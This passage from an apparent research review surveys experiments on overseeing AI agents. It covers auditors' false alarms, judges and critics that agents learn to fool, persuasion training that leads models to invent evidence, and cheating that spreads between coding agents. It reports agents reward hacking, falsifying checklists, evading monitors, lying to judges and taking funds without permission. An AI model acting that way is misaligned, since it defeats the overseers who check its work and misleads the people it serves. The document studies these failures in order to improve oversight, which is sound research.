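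The sandbagging result is less certain, because a model that sabotaged work on its own initiative might be more subtle than the one METR tested. METR had found no natural examples of deliberate sabotage, so it told a model to do tasks badly and edited the instruction out of the model's written reasoning. METR also found that auditors needed to read the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well. Reading the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, because the cheating is usually visible in the code.

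A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but how many of the alarms are real depends mostly on how common misconduct is. If $b$ is the share of sessions with misconduct, $s$ the share of those that the auditor catches, and $f$ the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

METR's records can't supply $b$, because it selected many of them for bad behaviour. A better guide is Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, who studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. Take one such behaviour, and an auditor with $s = 80\%$ and $f = 5\%$. Out of 10,000 sessions, it would give these results:

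| | METR's human-reviewed records | Real coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the behaviour | 62% | 2% |
| Real alarms | 4,960 | 160 |
| False alarms | 190 | 490 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 96% | 25% |

The same auditor looks almost perfect on the test, but in practice about three out of four of its alarms are false. Catching all 200 bad sessions would raise the share of real alarms to only 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%, even if the auditor caught no more bad sessions than it does now.

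The auditor would still be useful to a company with enough reviewers. The reviewers would read 650 flagged sessions instead of all 10,000, and one in four would contain misconduct instead of one in fifty. But the auditor would miss 40 bad sessions, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading carefully.

Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors like these are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but aren't yet good enough where it is important to catch nearly every case. The estimate works by correcting for false alarms. If the auditor flags a share $q$ of all sessions, then

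$$b = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With 650 alarms in 10,000 sessions, this gives $0.015/0.75 = 2\%$, the right answer. But the company has to know $f$ quite precisely. If the true false-alarm rate on its own sessions is 4%, the same 650 alarms mean that 3.3% of sessions are bad, and if it is 6%, they mean 0.7%. So when misconduct is rare, a company would need people to check many harmless sessions before it could trust the estimate.

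Training can make false alarms worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditor for finding concerning behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and kept false alarms low by including agents with no concerning behaviour.

### When the auditor and the agent make the same mistakes

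Having a second auditor check every alarm can reduce false alarms. In the example above, a second auditor with the same error rates and independent mistakes would confirm 128 of the 160 real alarms and only about 25 of the 490 false ones, so 84% of the confirmed alarms would be real. If the second auditor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it confirms all 650 alarms, and the company pays for a second audit that removes no false alarms. Language models' errors overlap considerably, so the benefit is probably between these two cases.

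Overlap between the agent and its auditor is more worrying, because it hides mistakes from the overseer. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic was a copy of the model whose answer it assessed, and it erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, judges with access to the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. They had adopted its judgment almost completely, so when the critic endorsed a wrong answer, the judge probably did too.

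An auditor may also adopt the agent's view of events while reading its records. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. METR relied on AI models to read about 1,300 records, some of them millions of tokens long. It reported that one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing without question. A model from another company might have been just as easily persuaded, so this doesn't show that the two OpenAI models shared a blind spot. Hall and Thompson haven't yet tested whether models are more lenient towards models from the same company.

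### Overseeing a stronger agent

Oversight gets harder as the agent becomes more capable than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which one side tries to evade or mislead an overseer, such as by hiding a malicious function in a program. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a much stronger system. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means the stronger player wins about ten games out of eleven, the estimated success rate was about half in debate and roughly one in ten in the other three games. These estimates already assume that oversight proceeds in steps, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one, and they fall further for stronger systems.

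The exact numbers depend on the games, one of which was a role-played escape from a fictional company, so the differences between games may be more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained little, perhaps because each faced an equally capable opponent. In the game with malicious code, extra capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. How quickly oversight weakens therefore depends partly on its design.

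*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to show that even rare audits can deter every type of agent from misconduct, as long as the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't find out in advance when an audit will come. If the agent can erase the evidence, a large penalty is no longer enough, and the developer has to make misconduct less rewarding or concealment more difficult. Stricter auditing then leads the agents that still misbehave to hide their misconduct better.

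## Experiments in which agents learn to exploit their critic

An agent that keeps the options its critic rates highest will keep some that the critic overrated, even if the critic is right on average and the agent isn't trying to fool it.

### Why scores rise faster than quality

Suppose a critic gives each draft the score

$$s = q + e$$

where $q$ is the draft's true quality and $e$ is the critic's error. Both vary independently from draft to draft, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

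Scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about $1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.5$. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of the winner's score, and the winner is only about 1.25 better than an average draft.

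In general, the real share of the gain is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the winner scores about 3.9 but is only 0.8 better than average. An error that raises every draft's score by the same amount does no harm, because it doesn't affect which draft wins.

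Now suppose the agent repeats this for five rounds, each time making 16 revisions of the last winner. Each revision changes quality and error by random amounts with the same spread as before. The result depends on whether the critic makes the same mistake every time it reads the same text:

| After five rounds | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's errors change at each reading | 7.5 | 6.25 |
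| Errors persist | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Errors persist, and quality stops improving after two rounds | 10.3 | 2.5 |

Inflation in the score accumulates if the critic's errors persist, but if the errors change, each new reading wipes out the inflation from earlier rounds. The last row is probably the most realistic, since an agent eventually runs out of real improvements but can keep finding features that the critic overrates. If those features make the work worse, quality falls while the score keeps rising.

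An agent that is a copy of its critic may need very little selection to exploit it. The agent writes what it finds convincing, and the critic finds the same things convincing, so even the agent's first drafts are likely to contain the features the critic overrates.

### Reward hacking within a conversation

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores inflate in this way without training. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge. The author started from one of 23 college application essays by real applicants and revised it five times, using the judge's comments and its scores for grammar, depth, detail and style. Three people also graded each version by the same criteria, and no grader saw more than one version of the same essay.

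With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last revision. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the end.

Most of the inflation in the judge's scores seems to have come from its conversation with the author. Pan and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model score each essay without seeing that conversation, and with GPT-3.5 its scores stayed close to the human ones. They suggest that the author and the judge were vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they were the same model, but if the essays had exploited a weakness in GPT-3.5, the fresh copy should have overrated them too. The judge may score an essay higher simply because the conversation shows that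 the changes it requested were made.

That explanation doesn't fit all the results. The team varied whether the author and the judge could each see one or three earlier rounds. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and larger when that number was three. It was not statistically significant when the numbers differed, even though the judge saw three earlier rounds in one of those settings. With 23 essays per setting, the test could easily have missed a modest gap.

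Feedback can also make an agent's output worse in ways that nobody is scoring. In related experiments in Alexander Pan's thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories and tried to make them more engaging over ten rounds. GPT-3.5 stood in for the public and chose the more engaging of two tweets. The tweets became more engaging by this measure but also more toxic, although average toxicity stayed at around 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity reduced the increase but didn't stop it.

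Error messages had a similar effect on agents using simulated tools. Agents committed more severe violations as they had to work around more errors. One agent was asked to send money to the user's friend. When it found too little in the account, it took the money from another account without asking.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, had models criticise their own failures. In one task, a model could earn its reward only by editing a checklist to claim research it hadn't done. After each failed attempt, it saw its low reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again. GPT-4o mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but did so in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. More capable models did it more often, in up to 97% of runs.

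The task could not be completed honestly, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would cheat in ordinary work. The models also exploited an automated reward, which is different from fooling a critic's judgement. But the result shows how an honest agent's self-criticism can lead it to a trick it would almost never try at first. Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to rewrite the program that calculated their reward. When McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on successful runs with reflection, it occasionally rewrote the program in two of three repeats. It never did so after training on successful single attempts.

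All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The older results are too mixed to clearly predict how newer models would behave. As a judge, GPT-4 gave less inflated scores than GPT-3.5, but larger versions of Claude 3 wrote more toxic tweets than smaller ones, and more capable models falsified the checklist more often. The results may differ because GPT-4 was a better judge as well as a better author, whereas in the other two experiments the agent improved while the measure stayed the same.

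### Training against a fixed judge

Training repeats this kind of selection many times and stores the results in the agent's parameters. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small agents on grade-school maths problems. The reward came from a frozen judge that was given the problem and the agent's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results on 200 new problems before and after 150 training steps, with three judges from the Qwen2.5 family. In the control runs, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct.

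| Agent | Source of reward | Agent's accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B judge | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| | 3B judge | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| | 7B judge | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| | Correct answers | 33% → 32% | – |
| 1.5B | 1.5B judge | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| | 3B judge | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| | 7B judge | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| | Correct answers | 61% → 65% | – |

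In every row with a judge, the judge accepted more answers after training, but the agent was no more accurate. On a larger test of 500 problems, rewarding correct answers raised the bigger agent's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges seem to have kept it from improving. The smaller agent made no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so the 7B judge may not be the reason its accuracy stayed flat in that run. But the 1.5B judge surely caused its fall to 9%.

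The agents exploited their critic with fluent, ordinary-looking solutions that contained mistakes. The 7B judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, where the agent added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The share of wrong answers that this judge accepted rose from roughly a fifth before training to about half late in training.

Agents ended up fooling a judge less badly when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). Engels and colleagues' estimates of oversight depend on the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it oversees. Wang tested whether this gap also determines how quickly an agent learns to fool its judge. In both comparisons he planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead in capability over its agent failed sooner, but it was also the less accurate judge. Twelve combinations of agent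 and judge are too few to settle whether accuracy or the gap matters more, but the results suggest that a large lead isn't enough to protect a judge.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied cruder flaws, such as some judges marking meaningless answers as correct. They could usually predict which flaw an agent would exploit first. An agent can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick by chance and the judge then rewards it, so they multiplied the rates at which these happen. If an agent gives 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 30% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers earns about one.

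In the main experiment, agents exploited their judge in 12 runs, always starting with the pattern that had the highest product. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. A developer could use this method to audit a critic before training, if the audit includes the right patterns. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, the agent exploited a different one in all four runs.

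These results probably overstate how quickly such tricks appear. The patterns were otherwise extremely rare, so the researchers had planted them in the agents' earlier training data. In three runs without planted patterns, agents did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Agents exploited the judge only on hard problems. When an agent rarely succeeds honestly, a trick may be the only rewarded answer in its group, so the trick gets a large group advantage.

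### Blind spots and persuasion

The 7B judge that accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28 had a blind spot, since it missed an error in plain view. An agent can also persuade a critic by adding claims or arguments that change how the critic judges the work. One way to distinguish the two is to remove the additions and score the work again. The score should fall if it came from persuasion and stay about the same if the critic can't detect the error.

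Wang's experiments show blind spots, as do most of Lyu and colleagues'. A few of the latter's patterns, however, are just claims to be correct, which is a crude form of persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a much more effective form in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as their gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained agents to follow general instructions, using the smaller judges to supply the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

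Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Agents learned to exploit these judges at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger judges took longer to exploit. Most agents eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell.

Other judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The problem remained, even though gpt-oss-120b's scores now rose along with theirs. Liu and colleagues read the answers of an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was getting high scores by giving the judge false information about what the task allowed and how good the answer was.

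The same agent also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in its training. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the agent scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Adding a warning about the trick to gpt-oss-120b's instructions didn't help. Agents based on two other models did less well on the benchmark, so the method may not work equally well for every agent.

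Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because their scores were similar even though the failures that followed were very different. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9.

### Separate contexts and held-out critics

The easiest remedy is to show the critic only the current draft. In the essay experiment, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essays about as people did, so this removed most of the score inflation. But it only corrects errors that come from the conversation. The agents still fooled Wang's judges, which saw each solution without any history.

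A *held-out critic*, which takes no part in choosing drafts or training the agent, can catch errors in the work itself if it makes different mistakes. In the example with 16 drafts, a held-out critic with independent errors would on average give the winner a score of 1.25, which is its true quality. If its errors have a correlation of $c$ with the first critic's, the average score is

$$1.25\,(1 + c)$$

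*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between models' forecasting errors. At that correlation, the held-out critic would give the winner about 2.2, which would hide most of the inflation.

This may have happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Their reasoning judges had learned from the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, so they probably shared many of its weaknesses. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the agents' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell in the usual way, and the hacking was easy to see. GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the smaller judges, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b.

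A fall in a held-out critic's scores is therefore a good reason to stop training, but a rise is harder to interpret, because the agent could have either improved or learned to fool both critics. Somebody has to read the answers to find out which. In this case a small sample would have been enough, because the agent used the same trick in all 100 answers that the researchers inspected.

### Adding or retraining a critic

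Another approach is to give the judge a critic that looks for errors the judge misses. Researchers tested this in a simplified version of the word game Codenames, using deliberately flawed overseers as judges. An agent gave a one-word clue meant to lead a partner to good words and away from bad ones. Each overseer was a short program that estimated how well the clue would work, and the agent's training reward depended on that estimate.

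One overseer, which ignored two of the four bad words, estimated that the agent's clues were worth 4.2 words on average, but their true value was 2.8. When the researchers also rewarded the agent for fooling the overseer, the true value fell to 1.7 while the estimate stayed at about 4. They then trained a critic to point out bad words that a clue might suggest. With the critic's help, clues were worth about 2.9, and rewarding the agent for fooling the overseer made little difference.

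The critic was less useful to an overseer that looked at every bad word but underestimated how strongly the clue suggested some of them. That overseer's decisions to accept or reject the agent's claims were right 72% of the time, compared with 91% for the overseer that ignored some of the words. A critic can point out something an overseer has missed, but this doesn't correct the error if the overseer then misjudges it.

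*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests the idea with much stronger models. The agent was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solving competition-style maths problems, and the judge was a smaller, frozen model, Flash Lite. When the judge saw only the agent's solution, the judge's scores kept rising while the agent's accuracy fell. When a trained critic also argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The agent's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

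A gain of 2 points is modest, but the agent's accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability matters more for tasks with no known answers, because developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower training, since the version with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the agent to write solutions.

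The critic also learned to hack its reward. It earned more when the judge rejected a solution, and in early trials it learned to write longer and longer objections until it persuaded the judge almost every time. Caddie's critic began writing out solutions for much the same reason, because doing so earned more reward. Limiting objections to 150 words prevented the problem, but it also stops a critic from explaining a complicated error.

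A developer can also keep retraining the critic as the agent changes. But the critic may forget how to spot old tricks while learning to spot new ones, and the agent may then return to the old ones. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) ran into this problem in *Escaping the Verifier* with a method they call RARO, in which a single model plays both agent and critic. The critic is shown an expert's answer and the agent's, and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. The agent earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie.

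When the critic trained only on the agent's latest answers, the critic's success began to swing wildly after about 300 steps. Eventually it called everything a tie, and the agent stopped learning. Cai and colleagues concluded that the agent was cycling through patterns the critic had forgotten. They inferred this from the swings, so it isn't clear whether the patterns exploited blind spots or persuaded the critic.

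Their solution was to take half of the critic's training examples from a store of all the agent's past answers. The results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of maths problems were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6% |
| RARO without stored answers | 35.4% |
| RARO with stored answers | 41.3% |
| Reward for correct answers | 50.9% |

Stored answers helped, but the learned critic was still clearly worse than a reward based on correct answers. On poetry, which has no correct answers, the agent's and critic's rewards kept fluctuating even with stored answers, although the poems improved overall as judged by GPT-5.

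### Approving one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reduces what an agent can gain from a flawed evaluation, without improving the evaluation itself. It addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent does something early on that earns it an undeserved reward later.

If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action at that step that maximises the expected value of

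$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA trains the agent to maximise only

$$r_i + A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can recognise as useful.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose any valid set of tests earns 1 point and passing them earns another. If the code passes thorough tests 60% of the time, writing thorough tests earns 1.6 points on average. Tests that any program would pass earn 2 points, so ordinary training rewards useless tests more. Under MONA, the point for passing doesn't count towards the choice of tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests even slightly more approval, the agent learns to write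 them.

That is roughly what happened over ten runs of each method. Ordinary training produced high measured rewards but code that did poorly on a separate set of good tests, while MONA produced lower measured rewards and much better code. MONA also stopped an agent that reviewed loan applications from hiding the applicant's nationality in its notes to get past a monitor, and an agent in a simple grid game from blocking the camera that monitored it. The agents could learn to hack the reward again if the overseer's approval depended on the results of the action.

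MONA does not stop an agent from fooling its critic in a single step. A fluent solution with a wrong sum, or an answer in which the agent lies to the judge, would still earn the same reward, so MONA would not have helped in the experiments by Wang or by Liu and colleagues.

MONA can make agents less capable, because they can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. When the Go program AlphaGo played its most famous move against Lee Sedol, experts at first thought it was a mistake, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They intended MONA for much more capable systems, whose plans people may not understand.

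Training advisors this way would remove their incentive to make agents dependent on them, but unlike Caddie's critics, they couldn't learn from what happens after their advice. An overseer would have to predict which advice will help, and Kimi K3's uneven record as a critic suggests that even a very capable model is often wrong about this.

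## Experiments in which advisors steer agents in unwanted ways

An advisor may steer an agent toward a worse decision because someone told it to, because it gains from that decision, or because its training rewarded only persuasion. Feedback can also lead to worse decisions when nobody intended harm.

### An advisor told to mislead

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six frontier models an advisor, GPT-5, and told it either to help them or to mislead them. In web navigation, the agents followed links between real websites to find a safe game download without installing a virus. In online shopping, they looked for the best of four listings and had to avoid a scam. In code merging, they chose between four changes to a program, only one of which properly fixed a security flaw. Before each decision, the advisor sent one or two sentences of argument, which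 the agent's instructions described as a suggestion from outside. The average success rates were:

| Task | No advice | Harmful advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online shopping (10 tasks) | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging (10 tasks) | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Harmful advice lowered the agents' scores by 40.6 points on average, and good advice raised them by 19.9. When shopping, agents with a hostile advisor did slightly worse than the 25% they would have scored by picking listings at random. Agents that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting harmful advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in web navigation and only 10 in code merging, but there were only four web tasks, so each was worth 25 points. The averages over all six models are much more reliable than the results for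 any one of them.

The agents could usually tell good advice from bad when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate suggestions from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Harmful suggestions averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54. The researchers conclude that the agents trusted the advisor too readily, and suspect that training on human approval taught them to go along with what others say. The instructions may also have contributed, since they required agents to reply with only a letter or number, so nothing prompted them to judge a suggestion before acting on it.

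Warning agents in the instructions that the suggestion might be helpful or manipulative raised their success with harmful advice by 18.1 points, although it made little difference in code merging. The same warning lowered their success with good advice by 15.6 points.

### Judging the action without the argument

Robinson and colleagues protected the agent better with a *vigilance harness*, a program that keeps the advisor's arguments away from the agent's decision. It calls the model three times, in separate conversations. One call reads the advice and extracts only the recommended action. Another rates that action with a number $v$ between −1 and 1, without seeing the advice. The last call chooses an action as if there were no advisor.

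The harness also keeps an estimate $\lambda$ of how helpful the advisor is, starting at 0.5. It treats $(1+v)/2$ as the likelihood of the rating if the advisor is helpful, and $(1-v)/2$ as the likelihood if it is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\lambda' = \frac{(1+v)\,\lambda}{(1+v)\,\lambda + (1-v)(1-\lambda)}$$

and the harness moves part of the way there:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.5\,|v|\,(\lambda' - \lambda)$$

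If the advised action differs from the agent's own choice, the harness follows the advice only when $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ is greater than $\tau$, the agent's estimated success rate without advice.

The harness protected agents mostly by ignoring the advisor. It raised success from 30.6% to 66.9% when the advice was harmful, close to the 71.2% that agents achieved alone, but lowered it from 91.1% to 73.9% when the advice was good.

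The formula shows why. Shopping and code merging involve a single decision, so $\lambda$ moves only once, from 0.5 to

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = 0.5 + \frac{v\,|v|}{4}$$

This can't exceed 0.75. An agent with $\tau = 0.7$ takes advice only if it rates the action above 0.89, but good suggestions in the shopping tasks averaged 0.65.

Whether the harness is worth using depends on how often advice is harmful. If a share $h$ of advice is harmful, the figures above give average success rates of $91.1 - 60.5h$ for an agent that listens freely, $73.9 - 7.0h$ with the harness, and 71.2 for an agent with no advisor. Listening freely is best when less than about 32% of advice is harmful, the harness is best between about 32% and 39%, and having no advisor is best above that. These thresholds are rough because they come from 24 tasks, but the range in which the harness is best is clearly narrow.

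A lower $\tau$ would have served the agents better in the two tasks with a single decision. At $\tau = 0.5$, the harness simply takes any suggestion that the agent rates above zero. Averaged over shopping and code merging, where agents succeeded 67% of the time alone, the results were:

| | Harmful advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 31% | 95% |
| $\tau$ = agent's own success rate | 65% | 78% |
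| $\tau$ = 0.5 | 57% | 97% |

This setting keeps nearly all the benefit of good advice and prevents most of the harm from bad advice. But it did badly in web navigation, where agents succeeded only 33% of the time even with good advice. They had rated the right links at just 0.05 on average, probably because so many of the sites looked dangerous. Because the harness depends on the agent's ratings, it also lost its advantage in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where agents were worse at spotting harmful moves and the plain warning protected them better.

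### An advisor with a biased payoff

An agent can still learn from hostile advice if it knows what the advisor wants. For example, if an advisor told to mislead argues hard against one change to the code, that change is probably the right one. An agent that knows an advisor's bias may also be able to correct for it.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models in the role of Crawford and Sobel's biased advisor. The models stated the true number plus their bias, whereas the theory predicts vague reports. If the true number was 0.40 and the bias was 0.12, a model would typically report 0.52. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

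An agent that knows the rule can subtract 0.12 and choose exactly the right amount, so the exaggeration gains the advisor nothing. On a scale where 1 means messages reveal the state completely, the models' messages scored 0.82 at this bias, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which often failed to send a usable message.

This is only partly reassuring, because the agent has to know the bias to correct for it. The researchers decoded the messages by comparing them with the true states, but an agent may never learn them. If it subtracted 0.12 from an honest advisor's report, its estimate would be 0.12 too low. Much real advice, such as a recommendation to merge one piece of code, contains no number to correct.

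The models also had nothing to gain by being vague, because an advisor does better with precise reports than with vague ones when the agent decodes every message correctly. So the experiment can't show what the models would do if vagueness helped them.

Some of the models were capable of giving strategically vague advice. When the instructions said how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have worked out the intervals or remembered the standard formula from their training data, but either would be enough to give such advice.

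### An advisor trained only to persuade

Those models had no training in the game. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade and found that the models began to invent evidence (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*).

The models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. The reward was the rise in the juror's estimated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The instructions told the prosecutors to be honest, but the reward included nothing for honesty.

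With a stubborn juror who began at 10%, a model with 4 billion parameters raised the estimate by 49 points before training and 86 points after it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the increase grew from 37 points to 86. Invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, although all the trials in the collection took place before 1914.

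The juror was easy to deceive because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. It could doubt what the evidence proved but had no reason to doubt that the evidence existed. This kind of scepticism made invention more common. The prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one. The prosecutor might have gained much less from inventing evidence if the juror could have checked claims against the list.

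The same models also made more false claims when they tried to sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks outside their training. Not all of these claims were deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues showed the models invented claims and asked whether they were true, models from later in training accepted more of them than earlier ones did. They made even more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial.

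The researchers then tried several remedies. The table gives the change in the number of forbidden tactics per trial, which include threats and misquoting evidence as well as invention:

| Remedy | Forbidden tactics |
|---|---|
| Rules listing allowed and forbidden tactics | Fell by 6% to 14%, then rose again during training |
| Rules and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Fell by 16% to 45%, then partly recovered during training |
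| Rules and a penalty for forbidden tactics | Fell by 55% to 57% |
| Rules, honest examples and a penalty | Fell by 61% to 72% |
| Training to recognise invented claims | Almost no change |

Models trained to recognise invented evidence did so almost perfectly, but kept inventing it because it still earned a reward. Some models given the rules identified the forbidden tactics in their reasoning and then used them.

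The penalty worked best because it changed the reward, though it also made the models less persuasive than training on success alone. It reduced threats and other pressure more than it reduced false claims. One possible reason is that it subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of tactic used in a trial, however often the prosecutor used it. Inventing six pieces of evidence therefore drew the same penalty as inventing one, and doing so still increased the reward whenever it raised the juror's estimate by more than 30 points.

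The model that imposed the penalty also counted the tactics afterwards, so the prosecutors may have partly learned to hide tactics from it, as agents in the last section learned to fool their judges. People who reviewed 30 trials, including some with penalised prosecutors, agreed with 95% of the model's judgments, so hiding is less likely to explain most of the drop.

Persuasion can become even more effective when the speaker is also rewarded for the listener's state of mind. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked a simulated listener after each turn whether it felt understood, found the speaker persuasive and was becoming more open to the proposal. Training the speaker on these answers as well as the outcome led to full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without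 them. The researchers designed the listener to resist repeated pressure, so crude pushing often failed. But none of the three questions covered whether the listener felt pressured, and a speaker could improve all three answers by saying something false.

### Advice from an agent that has learned to cheat

An advisor can also pass on a bad habit it learned for other reasons. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write code and rewarded them for passing automated tests that had loopholes. The models learned to cheat. Two of them then wrote plans, which other models without this training were asked to turn into code.

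One of these advisors clearly increased cheating in all 13 models that the team tested. When it could revise its plan after each attempt, the models cheated on between 2% and 41% of the problems, compared with at most 1% when the advisor had not learned to cheat. The other cheating advisor had a much weaker effect, of about 6% at most. Neither advisor had been rewarded for influencing others, and both wrote their plans in ordinary language.

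Adding a reviewer that could reject code reduced the number of cheats that got through, in some cases to almost none. But strictness had a drawback here too, because the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Cheating that spreads after a verdict

Even feedback from an automated check or an honest reviewer can spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to match particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

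In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automated check had marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

Part of the effect came from the verdict itself. In one comparison, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but this fell to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, and some said so in their written reasoning.

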